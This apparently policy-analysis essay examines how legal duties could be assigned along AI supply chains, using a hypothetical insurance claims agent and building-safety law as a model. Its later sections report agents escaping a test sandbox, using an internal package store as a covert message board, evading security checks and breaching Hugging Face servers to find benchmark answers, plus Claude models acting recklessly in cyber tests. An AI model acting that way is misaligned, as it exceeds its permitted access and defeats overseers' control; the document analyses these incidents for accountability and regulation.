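Suppose C's agent decides 3,000 claims a week. It pays the 2,700 valid claims and correctly refuses the other 300. On Monday 2 March, A replaces the hosted model with an updated version that follows long documents more strictly. B does not change its code. A's average test scores improve, but the agent now also applies an exclusion for gradual water damage to claims for burst pipes. As a result, it refuses 60 valid claims a week, including D's.

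If C watches its totals, it should notice the rise from 300 to 360 refusals in the first week, because with 3,000 claims a week, chance alone makes the number vary by only about 16 (one standard deviation). An insurer with 300 claims a week would see six extra refusals a week against a normal variation of about five, and would need roughly seven weeks of figures before the rise amounted to three standard deviations. If nobody at C looks until D complains on 1 June, the agent will have wrongly refused 780 claims over 13 weeks.

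Treating A's update as a major change might not have helped any of these people. The regulator would have had six weeks to examine it, until 13 April. A's application would have described a general improvement in reading long documents, with good scores to support it, and the regulator would have had no reason to test it on burst pipes. The regulator would probably have approved the update, and the wrong refusals would have started six weeks later than they did.

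Notifying B would have been more useful, because B has old claims with known answers. The update makes the agent refuse 60 of every 2,700 valid claims, or about 2.2%. If B tests the updated agent on 200 old valid claims, it should see four or five refusals, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.022)^200, or about 99%. But if A has already replaced the old model everywhere, B can only switch off the agent, try to correct the fault by changing the agent's instructions, or leave it running.

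### Fixed versions and notice periods

B needs to be able to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. OpenAI and Anthropic both let business customers choose a particular version of a model through their APIs, and announce in advance when they will withdraw it. With a fixed version, A's update on 2 March would not affect C until B decided to adopt it. B could find the burst-pipe fault in an afternoon and report it to A, and D's claim would go through.

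A statute could make this a duty by requiring A to keep each version available for a minimum period after releasing its successor. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is longer than the six weeks the building regulator has to decide on a major change. Sixty days should be enough for a claims agent, though perhaps not for a hospital that has to arrange a clinical trial. Keeping old versions running costs A money and uses computing capacity, so the period can't be very long.

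A fixed version generally keeps the weights the same but little else, so A can still change a filter, or the software that runs the model, as happened with the three faults that affected Claude in 2025. A duty on A would therefore have to cover everything in the model version, or at least require A to tell B about changes to the other parts. Private users of a chatbot would get little protection, because they generally take whatever version the company provides.

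Staying on an old version also means keeping its faults. If A's update had closed a security hole, B would have to choose between the old version, with a hole that A had just described in public, and the new version, which misread an exclusion. The building rule on emergency repairs offers a reasonable compromise. A could make an urgent change without notice, but would have to tell its customers and the regulator at once and justify the change afterwards. The rule should also cover tighter restrictions, because they can cause harm. A new filter against violent content, for example, might block the photographs that an injured customer sends with a claim.

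### Re-testing when behaviour changes

A regulator could keep the building law's three groups of change but sort changes by their measured effect. A would run the same tests before and after each change, whether to the weights or to one line of instructions. If the results stayed within agreed limits, A would only record the change. Otherwise, A would have to notify B and the regulator, and B would have to test the agent again. A few changes are serious enough that they would need fresh approval whatever the test results, such as removing a safeguard against weapons development. B might also need fresh approval before giving the agent power to make payments without a human's consent.

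This would have caught Grok's new instructions if xAI had run suitable tests, and developers would not have to apply for approval of small changes, the AI equivalent of a single fire door. But it depends entirely on the choice of tests. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before the April update, but not for flattery. In the claims case, a general set of tests would miss the burst pipes, and so would B's 200 old claims if B had collected them during a dry summer and none involved water.

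The limits are difficult to set. If A runs 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of harmless changes will trigger at least one false alarm. A could avoid this by loosening the limits, but small real changes would go unreported, and a small change can affect many people when thousands of firms use the model. A also has a reason to prefer loose limits, so somebody else should have to agree to them.

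Firms could hide a large change by dividing it into small ones. The housing ministry worries about similar "gaming" by landlords, who might avoid the Category A paperwork by making a separate application for each flat. For AI, the answer is to compare every version with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, ten updates could each raise the agent's error rate on claims by 0.3 percentage points, adding three points in total, without any of them exceeding a limit of 0.5 points per update.

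### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's method and the results meet the agreed standard.

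For example, a company might want to retrain software that looks for disease in eye scans so that it works with a new camera. Its plan would specify the test scans and the lowest acceptable accuracy. Under the plan, the company could release the retrained software only if it met that standard, and could do so the same week. A change that gave the software a different medical purpose would need a new application.

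B could write a similar plan for the claims agent. Before adopting a new version of A's model, B would run the agent on 1,000 old valid claims, including water damage and long policies, and go ahead only if it refused five or fewer. The March update would have failed this test, refusing about 22. If a version passed, B would send 5% of C's live claims to it for two weeks, with staff checking every refusal. A regulator would need to examine the plan once, rather than each version, so B could keep up with A's releases without waiting for approval each time.

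A could not write such a plan for the whole model. The FDA's method requires a device with a stated purpose, changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, and tests that show whether those changes worked. A's model has no single purpose, and A often discovers a new ability only after training. A could plan for narrower things, such as how well a new version must resist known methods of bypassing its safeguards. But the plan would not cover a dangerous ability that nobody expected, which would need a separate assessment.

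The plan also assumes that the firm following it controls the changes. Medical device companies decide when to retrain their own software, but B can test an update only if A announces it and keeps the old version running while B tests. Even then, B's test would protect only B's customers. Legislation would have to require B to report a failed test to A, and A to warn its other customers, because another insurer's agent might be using the same model to refuse burst-pipe claims.

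## When no one in the chain has both knowledge and control

A duty to test an update, warn customers or switch off an agent is useful only if the person who holds it can find out about a risk and act on it. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. In the claims case, developer A can repair the model but has never seen an insurance claim go wrong, while insurer C sees the wrong refusals but can only switch the agent off. If nobody in the chain has both knowledge and control, a law that names dutyholders might punish people for bad luck without making anyone safer.

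### How knowledge and control come apart

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators have always assumed that a firm can predict the risks of its own activities, control them and explain any failure. They give three reasons why a business that uses AI, such as C, may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage:

- A supplier knows about the risk but keeps it confidential.
- A supplier created the risk without noticing.
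- The risk comes from the way the suppliers' technologies interact, and appears only when the business starts using them.

A statute can deal with confidentiality by ordering a firm to disclose what it knows, but it can't make the firm disclose a weakness it hasn't noticed. Risks from interaction are even harder to address, because they can result from choices "all of which are reasonable on their own terms", leaving no firm fully to blame.

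Firms may also prefer not to know what their agents are doing. Reed and colleagues point out that an insurer that monitors its agent closely produces evidence against itself, while one that hardly monitors it can plausibly plead ignorance.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, described much of this before businesses made wide use of agents. Each firm controls its own component, and the system works only because data flows between the components. A firm can see only so far along the chain, and Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon". C can see B but may know nothing about the firms that supply A. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, most proposals for regulating algorithms assume that some firm has power over the system's inputs, structure or outputs, but often no single firm does.

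The argument is convincing against a law that puts every duty on the user, which is the kind of law Reed and colleagues criticise. They would keep the user mainly responsible but also regulate the user's suppliers. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, so this is not a conclusion the funder would obviously have wanted.

The argument is less convincing against duties in general, because a firm doesn't have to foresee the exact failure. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, on American negligence law, Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe the particular accident. Anyone could predict that a claims agent would sometimes refuse valid claims, even though nobody at C could have predicted that an update in March would make it misread burst-pipe claims. Abungu argues that excusing a developer because the path to the harm was novel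 puts responsibility in the wrong place. Blycha and colleagues likewise say that under negligence law the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not precisely how it happens. Somebody can usually foresee the kind of harm. Control is often the bigger difficulty, as four cases show.

### Open weights that strangers have altered

Suppose A publishes a model's weights. A stranger trains the safeguards out of the model and posts the altered copy under a pseudonym, and a criminal uses that copy to defraud pensioners. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it, and that the makers may not know anyone is doing it. The stranger controls the altered copy, while A understands the original but has no control over the copy.

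Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a stranger removes the safeguards and posts the altered file online. The company controlled the model until it published the weights, so the person to name is the executive who approved the release. Before publication, that executive could have paid outsiders to try to remove the safeguards, and could have kept the weights private if they succeeded within an afternoon. After publication, the executive can only issue warnings, although the website hosting the altered file could take it down. A regulator could in theory give the stranger a duty too, but it would first have to find them.

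The case is much easier if B downloads the altered model and builds a product on it. B's head of product chose the model, controls B's copy and knows what B is selling, so B can answer for it in the ordinary way. The scheme fails for open-weight models mainly when the person running the model is hidden, or is a criminal who would ignore the duty.

### A chain of agents from several firms

Suppose B's claims agent asks a second firm's agent to estimate repair costs and a third firm's agent to check for fraud. The estimates leave out VAT, as the documentation says. The fraud agent flags any invoice more than 15% above the estimate. Plumbers add VAT at 20%, so it flags an honest invoice of £1,200 for a £1,000 job, and B's agent refuses the claim, even though all three agents have done what their makers intended.

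If B chose the other two agents in advance, B's head of product is the person to name. That person could find the problem by running a few old claims through all three agents together, without needing to see inside the other two.

The problem is harder if B's agent recruits other AI systems while it works. Reed and colleagues note that an agent can do this, and that some of the systems may be untrustworthy. B's executive then can't test the combination beforehand, because nobody knows which systems it will include. The executive could still restrict the agent to an approved list, refuse any system that no identifiable company is responsible for, and log every exchange. B would lose some of the flexibility it was selling but regain enough control to hold a duty.

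Blycha and colleagues raise the harder possibility that agents from different firms could cooperate on something unlawful, such as fixing prices, without being told to. Each firm could name an executive to answer for its own agent, but none of those executives could see the whole arrangement or stop it alone.

### One model behind thousands of products

Suppose a fault in A's model causes one wrong refusal in every 10,000 claims. An insurer with 500 claims a week would see about one every 20 weeks, and would probably put it down to chance. If 2,000 businesses of that size used the model, it would produce 100 wrong refusals a week.

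Here the executive in charge of A's releases is the obvious person to name, because one repair would reach every customer. To find the fault, A would need reports from its customers, and somebody would have to combine them. A regulator could not easily do this by itself. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations in the AI industry depend on which.

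A's control is powerful but imprecise. If A withdrew the model while it looked for the cause, 2,000 businesses would lose access on the same day. Reed and colleagues call this dependence on a few suppliers a single point of failure. They also warn that agents built on similar models may start behaving alike even if the firms don't collude. If every insurer's fraud check made the same mistake about someone like claimant D, moving to another insurer wouldn't help, and no executive at any one insurer could see why.

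British financial law partly addresses this problem. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the main model developers to become candidates for designation. But a hundred wrong refusals a week would not threaten the financial system, so the regime would help a bank that suddenly loses its model more than it would help D.

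Wang and colleagues doubt that the model is the right thing to regulate and would rather regulate its uses. They argue that these uses have so little in common that rules for the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This is a good reason not to make A responsible for how insurance claims turn out, but it doesn't apply to a duty on A to collect fault reports and repair the faults, since that duty is the same whatever the model is used for.

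### A developer outside the jurisdiction

A may have no office, staff or property in Britain. Cobbe and colleagues list regulatory arbitrage, where firms place their operations under whichever law suits them, among the problems of supply chains that cross borders. A statute could require A to name a local representative, but a representative with no more power than EU rules provide would be of little use. The representative would need a contractual power to suspend the service for British customers, and enough money to pay a penalty.

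A might refuse and stop serving Britain. A's home government might also object. Reed and colleagues warn of this when discussing the critical third parties regime, under which British regulators plan to work with regulators in a supplier's home country. How well that works could depend on whether the home country has similar rules.

C is a more dependable dutyholder to name, because it can't sell insurance in Britain without a British regulator's permission. The regulator could forbid C to use any model whose developer won't provide the required information. C's claims executive couldn't repair the model, but could return the work to staff. A tower can't be moved abroad, and C's claims department is the part of the chain most like a tower in this respect. When a private user opens a foreign chatbot at home, the chain has no equivalent of C.

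### How often public reports name the firms

It would be hard to hold firms to a duty if the public record rarely showed which ones were involved in a harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Whose Risks Count?*, although they were mainly studying whether companies warn investors about AI risks. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and had a language model read the reports on each one. A human coder checked 100 incidents and agreed closely with the model.

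For every incident, the model recorded who provided the AI system, who used it and who supplied the component that failed. In the study's terms, which follow the EU AI Act, B would be the provider, C the deployer and A the component supplier. The model also recorded whether the reports named each party, only described it, or left it unknown. In 2018, for example, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The entry names Amazon as the deployer and lists the robot's maker as unknown.

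In 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse (45%), reports named no organisation that had provided or used the AI. This supports the worry about altered open weights, since fraudsters and makers of fake images have good reason to hide themselves and their tools.

A second language model independently coded a sample, and its codes agreed with the first model's more closely for providers than for deployers. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. A regulator working from press reports might therefore identify the provider more reliably than the deployer. A register of dutyholders would remove much of this difficulty for legitimate businesses.

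In 6,771 of the study's 9,001 incidents, no company registered with the American securities regulator was involved. Some of these incidents involved private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figure is not a count of untraceable incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after. In half of them, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies that only provided the system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 38% for those that both provided and used it and 24% for those that only used it.

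This pattern is weak evidence that users know less about a system's weaknesses than its makers do. Filings contain what a company thinks will matter to investors, which may be much less than it knows. Amazon might reasonably think that one accident in a warehouse won't affect its share price. A few companies, including Tesla, also account for much of the data. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk in its filings before 93% of its incidents.

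### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

Members of a team may leave a problem to one another even when together they could find and fix it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this behaviour in teams of AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

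Nobody could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between missing patients with sepsis and exceeding the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would exceed the budget, at an average of $1,445 per patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 points or less with two more. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less on another task, recommending news articles.

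Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't solve the problem either. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements.

The safety lead was another copy of the same model, following an instruction, so the experiment only resembles a trial of the building law's principal dutyholders. Unlike a human officer, the copy had no career to lose, no bonus that depended on finishing early and no lawyer advising it to write less down. Those pressures are why naming a person might produce either more care or more defensive paperwork, and the experiment can't show which.

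The safety lead could also read and change everything the team had made, so Srinivasan and colleagues gave one agent both knowledge and control, whereas B's executive can't open A's weights. The experiment used only Claude models, with a single model in each team, and had no boundaries between companies. It gives some support to the idea that a lead needs power as well as a title. B's engineers could apply it directly by appointing a safety lead if they build the claims agent as a team, though B's executive would still hold the legal duty.

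### How far the replies go

A supporter of named dutyholders can point out that buildings have long chains too. Nobody at Grenfell had complete information either, and the law made after the fire put principals in charge of coordination. This is a good reply where one firm picks the rest, as B does when it chooses the cost and fraud agents. It is weaker for A's model, because B can't direct A, and it doesn't help at all with a stranger who alters open weights.

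Another reply is that the law can move knowledge to whoever has control, as financial regulation has done with outsourcing. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to make sure their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms, which brought the suppliers indirectly under the rules. C could benefit in the same way, although Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about how an agent will behave. They also see contracts as limited because C has to know what to ask for. Sharing information would reveal the VAT mismatch but not a weakness that every firm had missed.

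A statute could also make a lead dutyholder responsible for the outcome, whatever it knew, and let it recover the cost from others. Data protection law partly works this way. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument. Reed and colleagues add that such duties tend to soften in practice, because a firm that follows a regulator's guidance can expect lenient treatment. The duty then becomes closer to due diligence.

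Holding C responsible for outcomes seems unfair if it means punishing C for something it couldn't have known. It is much fairer if it means making C correct the decision and pay what it owes, because C chose to use the agent and saves money by using it. Fraser and Suzor's condition should apply in full to penalties, especially those on named individuals, but it is a weaker reason against making a company put things right.

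The right to recover costs is worth little if A's contract excludes it or A is abroad. Mozilla (2025) proposes that firms along the chain share fault-based liability, with a lighter burden of proof and better access to evidence. It also proposes stricter liability in some cases. Extending the same help to C when it claims against A would make recovery more realistic. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could put firms off using agents if they cannot practically manage or insure the risk.

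| Case | A lead coordinates the chain | Firms must share information, and foreign firms need a representative | A lead answers for the outcome and recovers costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered open weights | Only if a business runs the model | Helps a business check what it downloads | Works against a business, which may have nobody to recover from |
| Chain of agents | Works if B approves the other agents | Reveals documented differences, such as VAT | Works, if the contracts allow recovery |
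| One model, many products | Weak, because B can't direct A | Works well: reports reach A, and warnings reach everyone | Works for single errors, but a common fault could ruin small firms |
| Developer abroad | Weak, for the same reason | Works if the representative has power and money | Protects C's customers, but recovery may fail |

The three replies cover everyone except hidden or criminal users of open weights. Against those users, the only useful duty is the one A has before it publishes the weights.

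### When A, B and C all acted reasonably

Suppose A's next update makes the model follow instructions more exactly, as customers had asked. B has always instructed the agent to refuse a claim if the customer gives no date for the damage. C has just shortened its claim form, which now asks when the customer found the damage instead of when it happened. The old model accepted either date, but the new one refuses 11 valid claims a week, including D's, because they don't say when the damage happened.

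A tested the update and gave notice of it. B retested the agent on old claims, all of which used the old form. C had no reason to think that a shorter form was a safety matter. Total refusals rose from 300 to 311 a week, which is well within normal variation.

C's routine checks are the best chance of finding the fault. Programmers in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues recognised 39% of hidden defects. If C's staff re-examine 50 refusals a week and recognise the same share of the wrong ones, they have about a 50% chance of finding a wrong refusal in the first week and a 94% chance within four weeks. None of the firms or their named executives should face a penalty for those weeks.

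Once C's staff find a wrong refusal, someone knows about the problem and the duties start to matter. C should stop refusing claims because a date is missing, and tell B. As the lead for the agent, B should compare A's notice, its own instructions and C's form, then rewrite the instruction, which takes a few minutes. B should also tell A, because other customers may have similar instructions. An executive at any of the three who learned of the problem and let the refusals continue would no longer have a defence.

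C should pay D and reopen the other refused claims. It should probably bear the cost itself, as it does when a claims handler makes an honest mistake, unless A or B broke a duty to share information or had agreed to contribute. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators expect an AI system to do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. If C's staff used to refuse 1% of the 2,700 valid claims each week by mistake, they made 27 errors a week, so the agent would meet that standard with 11. The regulator would then have no good reason to make C stop using the agent, but C would still owe D the money.

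## How duties are checked and enforced

The regulator of an occupied tower can demand proof that the owner is managing the building's risks, and can act against the owner before anyone is hurt. AI developers face much weaker checks. Outsiders usually see a developer's full safety evidence only if the developer invites them, and the laws on reporting incidents leave out many near misses. The best test of these arrangements so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's servers during an evaluation.

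### Checking an occupied tower

The principal accountable person must write a safety case report, which identifies how a fire could spread or the structure could fail and argues that the precautions are adequate. When the regulator tells that person to apply for a building assessment certificate, they have 28 days to do so. The application includes the safety case report, details of the system for reporting dangerous occurrences, and the strategy for involving residents. The regulator issues the certificate if it is satisfied that the accountable persons are meeting their duties, and can give them time to correct a failing if they can do so quickly. A refusal does not require residents to leave, but they can find out about it because the owner must display a certificate once it has one.

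Between assessments, the regulator relies on people to report problems. An accountable person who learns of a fire or structural danger likely to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people must notify the regulator at once and send a full report within 10 days. The duty covers dangers as well as accidents, so missing fire barriers could be reportable even if there has never been a fire. Principal designers and principal contractors have a similar duty during construction. For less serious concerns, a voluntary scheme called CROSS-UK takes confidential reports from anyone and publishes the lessons without names.

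Residents can complain to the principal accountable person and then to the regulator. At Grenfell, residents had complained about smoke ventilation, fire instructions and the quality of the refurbishment. BTW Media notes that they could not inspect hidden materials or demand a test of the wall. Their complaints were good evidence of poor management, but nobody could have expected residents to identify the cladding panels.

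If an accountable person breaks a duty, the regulator can issue a compliance notice that requires specific action by a deadline. If people are in imminent danger, it can issue an urgent action notice. Ignoring a notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and directors can be liable too. For serious or repeated failures, the regulator can ask a tribunal to put the building into special measures, which means the tribunal appoints a manager to take over the accountable persons' safety duties.

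Developer A could receive a compliance notice much as a landlord does. The European Commission can already require a developer to reduce a model's risks or restrict its sale. Special measures would be harder to copy because few people outside A could run its model, whereas a competent manager can take over a tower. A tribunal could instead give an outsider control over a few decisions, such as whether A may restart a test.

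### What the building regime has achieved

The regulator began calling in England's roughly 12,500 occupied higher-risk buildings for assessment in April 2024 and planned to assess them all within about five years. The owners of the last buildings assessed may therefore not have to defend their safety cases until 2029. They still have their duties in the meantime, but the regulator may know little about how well they are performing them.

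Cladding repair has been slow. BTW Media reports that by 31 May 2026, nearly nine years after the fire, work was complete on 1,672 (38%) of the 4,411 residential buildings over 11 metres that the government was monitoring for unsafe cladding. The completed buildings include those still waiting for building control to sign off the work.

This is a poor result for building safety, but it is weak evidence about whether naming dutyholders works. Many of the monitored buildings are under 18 metres and may have no accountable person. Repairs also depend on who pays, since an accountable person can know what is wrong with a wall and still lack the several million pounds needed to replace it. The regulator's delays at gateway 2 held up some repairs too.

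The same difficulty applies to improvements, which nobody can attribute to the new roles alone because a new regulator, new funding and new criminal offences came at about the same time. The government had also banned combustible materials in the external walls of new towers in 2018, four years before the Act, which is partly why those towers are safer. A fair test would compare how quickly owners found and fixed serious faults in blocks just above the 18-metre threshold and in similar blocks just below it.

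A more modest benefit of the roles is that if a tower has missing fire barriers, the regulator knows, or can find out, whom to serve with a notice, and that firm cannot reply that its managing agent was responsible. But knowing whom to serve does not necessarily prevent other dangerous faults. In March 2014 the London Fire Brigade issued a deficiency notice for Grenfell because about a quarter of its smoke-control dampers did not work. The authorities had found a fault and identified who should fix it, but the refurbishment still put combustible panels on the outside.

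### Safety cases for models

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are probably the closest thing in AI to a safety case report. METR reviewed part of one in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

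METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A building assessor would have to refuse a certificate on findings like these, or allow time for better evidence. The certificate depends on whether the accountable person is doing the job, so an owner whose tower is safe by luck should not get one. METR had no certificate to refuse, so Anthropic could publish the criticism, improve its methods and carry on. That is more than most companies would do voluntarily, but it leaves the company to decide whether to carry on.

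METR's reason for agreeing can also quickly stop being true. A tower's concrete frame will be much the same in five years, but Anthropic's next model may be able to do things the last one could not. If a model's certificate is based on its limited abilities, the certificate should expire when a more capable version appears, even if that is only weeks later.

Deployer B could write a more conventional safety case for the claims agent, because it can test what it says about the agent's performance. Suppose B argues that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of valid claims. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no wrong refusals in a random sample of 300 valid claims would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore support B's argument fairly well, provided the sample resembled insurer C's real claims. This method would not work for catastrophic risks from A's model,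 because nobody can draw a random sample of the situations in which the model might cause a catastrophe.

### What developers have to report

Europe, California and New York have each made developers report serious incidents, with different triggers and deadlines.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
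| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from loss of control or from access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

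New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's ordinary 15 days, but it helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. Most of California's triggers require somebody to have been hurt. None of the three laws would ordinarily require anyone to report D's wrongly refused claim, or hundreds like it.

Building law is better at catching near misses because it requires reports of dangers that are likely to cause harm. An AI equivalent might require A to report any case in which a model under test got past its containment barriers, whether or not it did any damage. Ziosi and colleagues, who support California's approach, also think the state must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

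### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion came mainly from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

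The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and found ways to use it as a message board and a route to the internet. They then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. California's attorney general says there were about 700 agents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

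OpenAI controlled the model, the test and the environment around it. Weaknesses elsewhere contributed, including flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face's software, and login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. This case is still much simpler than D's refused claim, because one company had both the knowledge and the control. The difficulty was that they were in different parts of the company.

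| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a named executive would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | Hear about it and stop the affected runs until engineers had closed the route |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | Have a rule in place that staff stop first and investigate afterwards |
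| 5–8 July | The security team opened an incident and rebuilt Artifactory; testing resumed | Refuse a restart until someone had explained the earlier escapes and switched on monitoring |
| 10–13 July | Agents found the exposed login details and broke into Hugging Face | Stop the test as soon as monitoring caught it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Check whether OpenAI's own tests were responsible |
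| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed unusual activity, traced it to its agents, then told Hugging Face and the public | Warn Hugging Face as soon as the connection was clear |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about eight weeks after its own staff had first seen agents on the internet, but only two days after 19 July. Counted from that later date, the notice fell within New York's 72-hour limit and California's ordinary 15-day limit. The laws would probably not have required a report of the late May escape, because it had not hurt anyone outside the company, even though that report would have had the best chance of preventing the intrusion.

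California's law might not have covered the July intrusion either, because nobody was injured. The law's trigger for deceptive models is the most likely to apply. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found in an independent assessment that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July security incident is a strong argument for a named executive. The people who handled it did not know what the other team had seen in May. Someone responsible for the whole test would have had a reason to ask, and staff would have known whom to tell. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning was also switched off for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

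But naming a responsible person would not have been enough, because the on-call staff in June had the power to stop the test and decided not to. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is close to the fixed stopping points that would help C's claims reviewers, and it is probably more useful than relying on a tired engineer's judgment at night.

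Anthropic had a similar problem with a simpler cause. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A dutyholder would have helped most by requiring someone to try to reach an outside website from the test machine before the test began.

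### Whether the EU can regulate a test

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents, which it found insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). It then sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Among other things, it asked whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

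On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The European Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies have a serious legal argument. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible never went on the market. The duty to report serious incidents likewise applies to marketed models. Stanciuc's report mentions the counter-argument that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but its drafters were thinking of planned trials and probably not of a model that escapes from a laboratory.

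As written, the exemption looks hard to overcome for the experimental model. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, if that model was already on sale in Europe. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset.

A university could do little research if it had to comply with the whole Act before every experiment, so the exemption is sensible for experiments that stay in the laboratory and threaten few people outside it. But that reasoning does not cover experiments that reach outside systems, as happened with Hugging Face's servers. Building law avoids this gap by giving the client, designers and contractors duties while the tower is still a building site. An AI statute should likewise give A duties from the start of training, at least for models able to break out of their test environment, and exempt small research projects.

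### Suing the developer

California has no specific duty to rely on, so it has used general laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI breached the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

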